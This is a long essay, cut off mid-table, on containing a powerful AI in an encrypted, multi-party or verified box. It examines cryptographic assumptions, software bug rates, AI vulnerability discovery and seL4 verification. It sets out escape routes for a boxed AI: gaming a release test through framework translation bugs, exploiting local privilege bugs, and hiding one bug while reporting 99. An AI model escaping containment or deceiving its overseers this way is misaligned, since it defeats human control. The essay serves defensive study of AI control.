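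An operator can't just build the box from symmetric ciphers, because computing on encrypted data needs mathematical structure. The whole-number scheme became a public-key scheme once its owner published a list of encrypted zeros, and a similar trick works for homomorphic encryption in general. So if secure public-key encryption were impossible, FHE would be impossible too. Green calls this possibility Minicrypt, a term from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo.

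A false assumption would not open the box by itself. Decrypting a ciphertext requires access to it, and Hal, the AI in Christiano's scenario, never sees the ciphertexts that it consists of. Even if Hal discovered a fast method for solving LWE, it would have no ciphertext to use it on, and the evaluator would go on doing the same additions and multiplications. But the operators would lose their proof that any escape would amount to an impossible feat of codebreaking, and would have to go back to looking for possible channels one at a time.

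The more direct danger comes from people or AI systems outside the box. Anyone with a copy of the ciphertexts and a fast way to solve LWE could decrypt Hal and run it without a box. The encryption therefore has to withstand the best mathematician outside, which may be another company's model, for as long as a copy exists. An attack found ten years later would still decrypt it, so the operators have good reason to destroy every copy of the encrypted AI once the run is over.

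### Chen's algorithm and the HAWK attack

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve LWE in polynomial time for certain settings. This means that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually enough to break encryption. Smart publicly analysed the consequences over the following days. On 15 April, the attack appeared to apply to BGV but not to TFHE. Two days later, after a closer reading, it appeared to apply to neither. BGV's errors are so small that the attack would have needed an enormous number of equations, and TFHE's are so large that it would have needed far too many repetitions. By 19 April, the claimed result no longer held, because Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step that Chen did not know how to repair.

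LWE survived, but for nine days even specialists who could read the whole argument could not be sure that it would. If an AI found a correct method and kept it secret, they would have nothing to examine. Even a correct version of Chen's algorithm would not have let anyone decrypt Hal immediately, because it would have needed a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

The next scare involved a different lattice problem, and this time the attack worked. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. It had passed two rounds of expert review in two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in lattice cryptography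 and mostly helped organize the project. One of the model's parallel copies rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK using a different mathematical approach, with help from GPT-5.6. The designers withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

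FHE does not rely on the problem behind HAWK, which is finding how to turn one lattice into another with the same structure. Anthropic says that the attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect lattice cryptography in general. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the length of HAWK's keys would restore the intended security, though it would remove most of the scheme's appeal. The operators of an encrypted AI could guard against a similar unexpected attack by making their keys much longer than known attacks require, but longer keys would help little against a practical polynomial-time attack.

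Green was most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. In two years of review, experts had evidently not exhausted the methods they already knew, so it is less reassuring when another problem goes unsolved for a similar period.

### The refuted hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which you choose true or false for each of many variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes exponential time, and the hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis.

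This does not make every hard problem easy. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that it would not establish that P equals NP. The new algorithm also saves no time at realistic sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of its two versions differs from trying every combination only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

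FHE never relied on ETH directly, but the two are connected because you can rewrite an LWE problem as a logic puzzle, and a faster method for the puzzle may then give a faster method for LWE. This works best if the rewritten problem is short, which favors the compact, structured versions of LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, works this out for Ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. If the errors are small enough, the exponent in the running time grows slightly more slowly than the number of unknowns. The exponent shrinks by roughly the square root of a logarithm, or a factor of about four for 65,536 unknowns, ignoring constants. Those constants matter in practice, and the paper expressly does not claim a practical attack.

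A subexponential attack would not necessarily make FHE unusable. Such attacks on RSA, an older public-key scheme, have been known for decades, and RSA has remained usable with longer keys.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

A result from November 2026 bears more directly on the assumptions behind FHE. Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that these two problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

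The time an attack takes depends on the degree, n, which is the size of each structured block. An exponential attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the new one takes about n^(log n) if the number of blocks stays fixed. Ignoring constants, increasing n from 1,024 to 32,768 would raise the number of steps from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2³²⁷⁶⁸ for the exponential attack, but only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²²⁵ for the new one. Longer keys would then add much less security than people had thought.

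The real constants are gigantic. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that Anthropic briefed beforehand, estimated how much computation it would take to attack the new US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale "galactic" and says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short for the smallest versions. Older attacks on the same standards need less computation, and even those are infeasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen.

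The new attack may threaten FHE more than it threatens the standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, and the resources the attack needs rise steeply with the number of blocks. Ring-LWE has only one block, so BGV and BFV become more secure by raising the degree, but the attack also gains the most as the degree rises. Smart gives typical degrees of 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ for BGV. No one has reported breaking an FHE scheme this way, and the attack would need a huge quantum computer. But CIRG expects improvements in the near future, and an operator who wants to keep an encrypted AI for decades would have to allow for them.

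Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on plain LWE, which has no repeating pattern, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind it. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. Aaronson had asked years earlier why the standards should "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would have allowed a less structured problem. The same question applies to an encrypted box, whose operators would presumably accept a few extra kilobytes for safety more readily than a web browser's designers would. Plain LWE can also support FHE, but it needs larger keys and more computation.

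### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Because the main standards rest on Module-LWE, this suggests that the problems behind FHE are unaffected, although the companies did not mention FHE.

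The secrecy matters because trust in a cryptographic assumption rests on a public record of many failed attacks and no successful one. If the strongest attackers are now unreleased models whose successes may stay secret for months, that record is less informative. CIRG had already asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Such a list of failures would be about the most useful evidence the operators of an encrypted box could get.

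Attacks of this kind can also build trust. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. That seems right, and a problem that has resisted the best AI systems has passed a harder test than one that has resisted only people. But someone who boxes an AI because it is more capable than any before it can't have tested the encryption against an equally good mathematician, unless the boxed AI is no better at mathematics than its predecessors.

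An encrypted AI would depend on both a sound assumption and a sound scheme built on it, and the first does not guarantee the second. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in published designs, several of them lattice-based, and eight failed. One was a voting protocol that did not let a coerced voter hide their vote. In every case the flaw was in what the designers had built on the assumption, not in the assumption itself.

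For ordinary users, CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them. In principle, an operator could do the same by running one FHE scheme inside another, but this would multiply the slowdown. It would also be hard to find two schemes with independent foundations, because most FHE is based on lattice problems.

### Terrisse's search for a box without assumptions

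A box with the perfect secrecy of a one-time pad would not depend on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve. In 2023, Lysandre Terrisse planned to build one from a scheme by Min Liang that would run on a quantum computer and was supposed to be both fully homomorphic and perfectly secret.

Within about four months, Terrisse found that the scheme leaks. *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* shows this with an operation that flips one bit if another bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing. When the operation left the hidden data unchanged, it also left the ciphertext unchanged, so an evaluator could learn the controlling bit just by comparing the ciphertext before and after. Whole programs leak in the same way. If a program returned to its starting point every two steps for one input and every three for another,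 the ciphertext would repeat at the same intervals. An observer of an AI box could therefore tell one hidden program from another, and the argument that Hal can't affect the outside world would no longer work.

Terrisse found a partial fix in which one person holds the key and another holds the ciphertext. Both update what they hold at every step, without communicating. This worked for a family of quantum operations called Clifford gates, but those gates alone can't run every program. Adding the T gate would make that possible, but Terrisse showed that this method can't handle the T gate without additional qubits (the quantum version of bits). The next option to try was a second scheme by Liang, which uses additional qubits.

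Terrisse also tested the idea with ordinary bits. One helper gets the key of a one-time pad and the other gets the ciphertext, so neither learns anything about the message. In a computer search through small functions, the only ones the two helpers could compute without talking to each other were those built from XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR is addition without carrying. To run arbitrary programs, the helpers would also need multiplication.

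In July 2026 Terrisse dropped the quantum approach and proposed secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several machines compute something together without any of them learning the data. The proposal uses at least three machines, which are allowed to communicate. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson had discovered such a method in the 1980s, and so, independently, had David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård.

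### Secret sharing among three machines

MPC starts by splitting every secret number into shares. For example, to share the number 5 using arithmetic that wraps around at 7, its owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. Machine 1 gets the height of the line at x = 1, which is 8, or 1 after wrapping around. Machine 2 gets the height at x = 2, and machine 3 gets the height at x = 3. The secret is the height at x = 0, which no machine receives.

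| What the machines hold | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 5, on the line 5 + 3x | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Shares of 1, on the line 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of the shares, on the line 6 + 5x | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Products of the shares, on the curve 5 + 6x + 6x² | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Machine 1's share shows that the first line has height 1 at x = 1. For each of the seven possible secrets, exactly one slope takes the line through that point, and all seven slopes were equally likely. The share therefore reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power the machine has. Two machines that combined their shares could draw the line and read off the secret.

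The machines can add the two secrets without communicating. Each machine adds its own two shares, and the results lie on a new line whose height at x = 0 is the sum of the secrets, 6.

Each machine can still multiply its own two shares, and the hidden value is still correct, since 5 × 1 = 5. But the product of two lines is a curve, which takes three points to determine instead of two. Multiplying two such curves would give one that needs five points, and there are only three machines. The machines therefore have to turn the curve back into a line after every multiplication, which none can do alone because each holds only one point.

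In the version that Terrisse describes, which follows Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, the machines first create a random number together. Each machine contributes to it and holds a share of it, but none knows the total. They add the random number to the product and reveal only the sum, in which the random number completely hides the product. Each machine then takes its share of the random number, this time from a straight line, and subtracts it from the sum. The machines now hold shares of the product on a line and can go on computing.

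With addition and multiplication, the machines can run any program. The owner splits the AI's code into shares and sends one set to each machine. The machines then jointly run a publicly known interpreter. The output also stays split until enough machines combine their shares. Terrisse has run simple grid-based programs, such as Conway's Game of Life, this way.

The safety argument is Christiano's, applied to each machine separately, because the data any one machine handles looks the same whatever the AI is doing. This version holds however much computing power an observer has, while Christiano's holds only against observers with feasible computing power.

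### What MPC assumes instead

Terrisse's version needs at least three machines, and no two of them may pool their shares. Each machine must have its own source of real randomness, and each pair needs a private link that nobody else can listen to or send false messages on. All the machines must also follow the protocol. Cheon and Jang observe that most FHE research makes a similar assumption, usually that the server may try to learn about the data but will follow its instructions.

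Unlike a mathematical conjecture, these assumptions are about machines and the people who run them, and you can inspect and guard machines. For example, three rival governments could each run one, and would have good reason not to combine their shares. But all three would have to keep refusing for as long as anyone kept the shares, because any two sets would be enough to rebuild the AI's code. The proof also covers only what happens at each machine separately, so it doesn't rule out physical leaks from one machine to another.

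The private links could easily reintroduce a hardness assumption. Computers normally set up a private connection with public-key cryptography, which relies on the kind of problem that MPC was supposed to avoid. To avoid this, the operators would have to guard the cables along their whole length or hand-deliver truly random keys with as many bits as all the messages the machines will ever exchange. An AI's computation involves an enormous number of multiplications, each of which requires messages, so they would need a great deal of key material.

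MPC also depends more on ordinary software than FHE does. A badly written FHE evaluator can't reveal the AI, but in MPC a programming error that sends one machine's shares to another exposes the secret. An intruder who breaks into a single machine learns nothing, but if all three run the same operating system, the same bug will probably let the intruder into the others.

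## Exploitable bugs in the code a box depends on

Every box depends on ordinary software. An encrypted box needs it to generate the key, decrypt the verdict and run the release test, and an ordinary sandbox usually relies on an operating system. The case against boxing rests on two assumptions, that this software contains exploitable bugs its makers don't know about and that a capable AI would find one before they fixed it. Both became easier to check in 2026, when AI systems searched much of the most widely used software and found thousands of bugs.

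### Why testing misses bugs

A test shows only that a program handles one input correctly. Even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Testers therefore try a sample, typically some ordinary cases and a few extreme ones, such as zero or an empty file.

Parts that work on their own can also fail in combination. Twenty on-off settings allow about a million combinations, and nobody tests them all. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (Peng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Concrete, a framework that translates ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. A program that should have returned 3 could return a number like 19,796 just because its author had declared one input to be 16 bits wide. Another program worked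 on an ordinary processor but gave wrong answers on a graphics chip.

A bug triggered by only one input in a trillion may never affect an honest user, but an attacker who finds it by reading the code can supply that input on the first try. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a program will withstand an intelligent attacker.

Such faults can survive for decades in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Teams including Google's had audited it for more than twenty years, and automated tools had fed it unusual inputs for millions of hours of processor time. An AI system still found twelve new vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Three dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL, inherited from an earlier library. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* explains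 that the team behind the system deliberately targeted some of the most heavily tested software in existence.

### Estimating how many bugs a box contains

Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average defect density of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code. It gives about 0.5 for released products from one division of Microsoft, though that figure dates from 1992.

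These densities include only the faults that people have found. Peng and colleagues found 15 in Concrete, which is probably less than 0.1 per 1,000 lines, since FHE frameworks often have hundreds of thousands of lines. But they found those 15 with one new testing tool in one campaign, and the real density could be much higher. When they ran a well-known general-purpose tool on Concrete with the same testing budget, it found a few crashes and none of the silent errors.

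The programs a box might depend on differ enormously in size. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote to run virtual machines with as little code as possible, had about 50,000 lines in 2020.

As a rough illustration, suppose that code contains 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines and that 1% of faults are exploitable. The 1% is only an assumption. A million lines would then contain 500 faults, 5 of them exploitable. If faults occur independently, the chance that a program has no exploitable faults is e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number of exploitable faults.

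| Lines of code | Comparable software | Expected exploitable bugs | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A small program written for one purpose | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50,000 | Firecracker | 0.25 | 78% |
| 300,000 | An FHE framework | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | A large application | 5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000,000 | The Linux kernel | 200 | Practically zero |

On these assumptions, the size of the trusted base matters most. McConnell's range for the industry average spans a factor of 25, but Linux is 4,000 times as long as a 10,000-line program, so a team would have to be extraordinarily careful to make up for the difference in length.

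The estimate ignores that faults cluster in new and complicated code, so two programs of the same length can have very different numbers of them. A confined program can also reach only part of a kernel. Much of Linux is drivers for hardware that any given machine doesn't have, and a strict sandbox blocks most of the rest. If a box has several independent layers, an AI needs a bug in each. The estimate also leaves out faulty hardware, wrong settings and careless staff, any of which can let an AI out even if the box's code has no bugs.

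Firecracker was one of the better cases in the table, but Anthropic (2026) lists a serious memory bug in it that could let code inside a virtual machine affect the host computer. Firecracker also relies on the Linux kernel to run its virtual machines, so its own 50,000 lines are only part of the trusted base.

### Published faults in FHE software

If the trusted code in Christiano's scheme were 10,000 lines long, the illustrative estimate would give a 95% chance that it contains no exploitable bug. But developers would probably build it with existing FHE software, which is much longer, and researchers have found several kinds of fault in that software.

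Peng and colleagues tested three frameworks, Concrete, Google's HEIR and IBM's HELayers, and found 21 previously unknown bugs. Five caused crashes. The other 16 were silent: the program finished normally, but the decrypted answer was wrong. In some cases the framework chose unsuitable encryption parameters. Concrete, for instance, underestimated what a long calculation needed, and the accumulated noise corrupted the result.

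A different problem affects CKKS, a popular FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic. Most schemes remove the noise at the end, but CKKS treats it as a small rounding error and leaves it in the answer. Long calculations then need much less computation, which suits machine learning, where a slightly wrong number rarely matters. But the noise also hides the key. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that someone who sees both the encrypted data and the decrypted results can sometimes recover the whole secret key. They did this within seconds in some cases, and all the main open-source libraries that offered CKKS were vulnerable.

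The programmers had made no mistake. CKKS is semantically secure, but semantic security is defined for an attacker who sees no decrypted results. For an exact scheme this makes no difference, because an attacker who knows the input and the calculation can work out the answer anyway. An approximate answer contains extra information that the attacker couldn't work out that way. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition and proved that, for any number k, some approximate schemes are secure while the owner shares k results and completely insecure after one more.

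One remedy is to add fresh noise to a result before sharing it, which the widely used library OpenFHE offers as an option. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), researchers have since shown that this protection can fail if the operator chooses the parameters for one calculation and then runs a different one. The operators of an encrypted AI would therefore have to choose the parameters again whenever they changed the computation behind a result they meant to share.

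Even a single yes-or-no answer can reveal something about the key. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied customers who check each decrypted result and visibly accept or reject it. A dishonest evaluator could recover the full key from these answers without breaking the underlying mathematics. This took on average between about 340 and 109,000 answers, depending on the settings.

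### Which faults would help an encrypted AI

An ordinary sandboxed program might use a memory bug to take over the computer it runs on. Hal, the AI in Christiano's scheme, can't do this to the evaluator because it doesn't see or choose the scrambled numbers there. Peng and colleagues found a memory error in Concrete that could crash a server, but if such an error occurred in an encrypted box, the operators would only lose a run.

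Silent errors in Hal's own computation would not let it out either. They would make it think less clearly or produce nonsense, so it would be less useful to people who want it to find a cure for a disease. The same errors are much more dangerous in the release test. In some calculations, HEIR could treat −1 as 255, so a program meant to subtract a debt from someone's wealth would add a large multiple of the debt. A test meant to deduct points for every sign of danger could add points instead.

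If Hal had learned about a framework's known bugs before the run, it could look for an output that the faulty test would accept. A programmer who read the original test would not see the error, because the framework introduces it during translation. The trusted base therefore has to include the framework that translates the test, even though it excludes the evaluator that runs Hal. The operators could translate the test with two unrelated frameworks and require both versions to accept the output, which would catch errors that only one framework makes.

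The CKKS problem matters when someone who has the ciphertexts also sees the decrypted results. *mmFHE* (2026) describes a system for analyzing encrypted radar data that avoids the problem by never giving the cloud company a decrypted result. An AI's operators could do the same with Hal's verdict, but they might want to publish the new AI's final message, especially if it contained a cure. They would then have to destroy the ciphertexts first, use an exact scheme that practically never decrypts wrongly, or add enough noise to the message.

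The attack that Bian and colleagues describe requires control of the evaluator. Hal doesn't have that control, but a dishonest employee or an intruder might, and would see whether the operators accepted the verdict. A single yes or no reveals at most one bit of information about the key, which is almost nothing. The danger grows if the operators keep the same key and run Hal thousands of times in the hope of an acceptable answer. Using a fresh key for every run would prevent this and take little computation compared with running the AI.

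### How well AI finds unknown bugs

Until recently, maintainers of free software mostly saw AI-written bug reports as a nuisance. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls them "unwanted slop" and explains that a model could invent a plausible bug in moments, while a programmer needed much longer to show it wasn't real. Within a few months, Mozilla was using AI to find more real bugs in its Firefox browser than ever before.

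Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, Techzine reports. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. A browser is a good test here because its makers already assume that websites are hostile and have spent years strengthening its sandbox.

Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to the same model so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. In roughly a month they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

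Anthropic has also been using its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, they had reported 37,966 possible ones. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed that 94.2% were real. But the firms counted a bug as real even if the program's maintainers didn't think it worth fixing, and many of the bugs wouldn't help an AI escape from a box.

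Some of the bugs that Anthropic has published are in code that a box could depend on. They include flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain full control of a computer. A flaw in runc, which starts the software containers that many sandboxes use, could let a container write to the host's files. Several of the bugs are in cryptographic libraries, including one in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Code that handles keys is often shorter and more carefully written than most, but these results suggest that operators shouldn't assume it is sound.

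Commercial software shows a similar pattern. Microsoft disclosed about 900 vulnerabilities in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). A year earlier it had fixed around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

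These counts are strong evidence that large programs contain exploitable bugs their makers don't know about. They are less informative about how many remain, because a rising count could mean either that there are an enormous number of bugs or that AI is quickly finding most of them.

### The argument that AI will remove most bugs

In an August 2026 post on Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green predicted that major software would probably run out of remotely exploitable bugs within two years. He thinks AI is using up the supply, as developers work through decades of accumulated bugs and start to have AI check new code before anyone else sees it. He doubts that they will find every bug, but expects them to run short of useful ones fairly soon.

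Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is even more optimistic. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI mostly finds the same kinds of bug as people, only much faster, a thorough search might leave few behind.

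Defenders also have a lasting advantage, because once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against the fixed version (Bruce Schneier, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*). In *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026), Schneier predicts that the number of reported vulnerabilities will keep rising for a while and then fall as AI runs out of new ones to find, though nobody knows how high it will go or how quickly it will drop.

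Using AI to remove bugs is a serious challenge to the case against boxing. In the illustrative estimate, a million lines of code hold an average of 5 exploitable bugs. If AI removed 90% of them, the chance of having none would rise from 0.7% to 61%. If it removed 99%, the chance would be 95%, the same as for a program one hundredth the size. A sandbox that looks hopeless today might become fairly reliable even if its code stayed the same size.

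However, Green's prediction covers only remotely exploitable bugs, which an attacker can use from another computer. A sandboxed AI is already running programs on the machine, so it can also use bugs that give a local program more privileges than it should have. Of the 1,093 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let an attacker raise their privileges on a device. Software could become almost impossible to break into from outside and still have bugs of this kind.

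The prediction is also about major, well-maintained software, whereas a box may include an obscure driver or a small tool that one volunteer maintains, and developers keep adding new code. Green also worries that if unknown bugs disappear, police and intelligence agencies, which have relied on them to get into phones, may press companies to build in deliberate means of access. A box based on such a product would have a vulnerability in its trusted base that the product's makers did not intend to fix.

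### From finding bugs to fixing them

A bug that has been found can still be exploited until it is fixed. By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of fixes for only 629, about 12%. Some of the others may not have been worth fixing, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes. But it wrote in May that several maintainers were badly overloaded and that a few had asked it to slow down. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to fix on average.

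The public then has to install the fix. Schneier warns that AI can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out how to attack everyone who hasn't updated, which leaves people almost no time to update safely once the fix is out.

The operators of a box are in a better position than the public because they can stop the AI, patch a handful of machines and restart it, and they don't have to let it read about new vulnerabilities in the meantime. Companies that fix their own code also seem to move faster than volunteers. Anthropic reports that customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. An operator with the source code and enough staff could do much the same, although testing a repair to a shared component can still take time.

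But the operators can fix only the bugs that someone has reported to them. Anthropic held back most of its findings while it waited for people to check them, and by November it had reported about 13% of them. The security company VulnCheck found 18 published cases in which maintainers had fixed a bug before Anthropic reported it. Other people were evidently finding some of the same bugs, and attackers could too.

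The operators of a box could, in principle, use such overlaps to estimate how many bugs are left and judge whether a search is nearly finished. Suppose two teams search a program independently and each finds 100 bugs. If 50 of the bugs are the same, the program probably contains about 200, but if only 2 are the same, it probably contains about 5,000. However, models trained on similar data probably find and miss similar bugs, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

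### Who searches first, and with which model

So far, defenders have often been able to search for bugs with the newest models before attackers could. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public at first and gave it to organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company invited about 150 more in June. This head start was temporary. Green notes that OpenAI soon had models with similar skills, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models anyone can download.

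An AI box must be secure against the model inside it. Operators can use the best existing model to find and fix bugs in their sandbox, but the more capable model they then put inside may find bugs that the older one missed.

Firefox provides some evidence that this gap can be large. Mozilla had already searched Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, it found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Part of the difference may come from more computing time, better tools or more practice, rather than from the model. Even so, many vulnerabilities remained after the first search.

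The defenders have advantages that could make up for a moderate gap in ability. They can read all the source code, run thousands of copies of their model and spend months looking for bugs, while the boxed AI may have a few days and limited computing power. They can also remove any component they don't need. It is much less clear that these advantages would help against a system that could recognize an entirely new kind of flaw, because a weaker model may not find such a flaw however long it runs.

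The operators could ask the new model to search its own box for bugs. But they would have to run it before they knew that the box was safe, and a hostile model could report 99 bugs and hide one more. They could plant a few bugs to see whether the model reports them, though a sufficiently capable model might recognize which ones were planted.

All of this is easier with less code. A team can search 10,000 lines repeatedly, using several models and people who understand every line, which is impossible with 40 million. For a program that short, the team may even be able to prove mathematically that certain kinds of bug are absent, so ruling them out no longer depends on who is better at searching.

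## What formal verification and hardware isolation leave out

A team can't be sure it has found every bug in a program, however long it searches. In formal verification, somebody writes down exactly what the program should do and proves, with a computer checking every step, that it does so for every possible input. An AI can't exploit a bug that doesn't exist, however much better it is than its builders at finding bugs. The operators could then run the verified code on hardware that keeps the AI physically separate from the software supervising it. This combination is probably the strongest reply to the premise that every box contains exploitable faults.

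### Specification, proof and checker

Suppose a program finds the midpoint between two whole numbers in the obvious way, by adding them and halving the sum. If the computer stores numbers in 32 bits, any sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps around to a smaller number, so the midpoint between 3 billion and 4 billion comes out as about 1.35 billion. Tests that use only small numbers would miss this bug.

Verification starts with a **specification**, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here it could be that the result is never less than a or more than b. Anyone who tries to prove this for the add-and-halve method will find the bug, because the proof fails at the sum, which might wrap around. The formula a + (b − a)/2 avoids the bug. Because b − a is never negative, half of it lies between 0 and b − a, so the result lies between a and b, and no intermediate number is too big to store. This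 short **proof** covers every pair of numbers, whereas testing them all would take centuries.

Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check reliably, so they use a **proof checker**, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the proof's author or even read the proof. They do have to trust the checker, but the part of it that must be correct can be small.

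The specification above needs more care, because a program that always returned `a` would also satisfy it. The checker would accept a proof of that, although `a` usually isn't the midpoint.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is the best-known verified operating system kernel. It is a microkernel, so it does only a few essential jobs, mainly keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Drivers and file systems run on top of it as ordinary programs, so a bug in one of them doesn't give an attacker control of the whole machine. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *seL4*).

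The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, code written directly as processor instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. By 2015, new features and further proofs had brought the total to around 500,000 lines of proof. The original work took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that it required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At that rate, verifying the 40 million lines of Linux would take more than 90,000 person-years.

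The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists what its developers have proved so far, starting with the 2009 result:

- The C code does what the specification requires and nothing else. This rules out whole classes of bug, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
- The processor instructions do the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it.
- A program running on the kernel can't change data, block other programs' access to resources or learn their information without authorization.
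- The system starts up with the permissions that its designers wrote down.

Some proofs apply only to certain versions of the seL4 kernel, but coverage is growing. Gerwin Klein reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% in a year.

In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. Ordinary code of the same length, about 10,000 lines, would contain five faults at the rate assumed earlier of 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The developers were evidently looking for defects, because they found small ones in every kind of unverified code in the kernel over the same period. They also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, including the one for multiple processor cores. The multicore version matters for boxing because the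 computers that run large AI models have many cores.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which seL4's proofs hold, and several of them pose difficulties for an AI box.

| Assumption | Why it matters for a box |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct | They handle entry to and exit from the kernel, which the AI's programs trigger constantly |
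| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | The main proof starts only after the kernel has loaded properly |
| The hardware works as the model describes | A design flaw or tampering can make the proof irrelevant |
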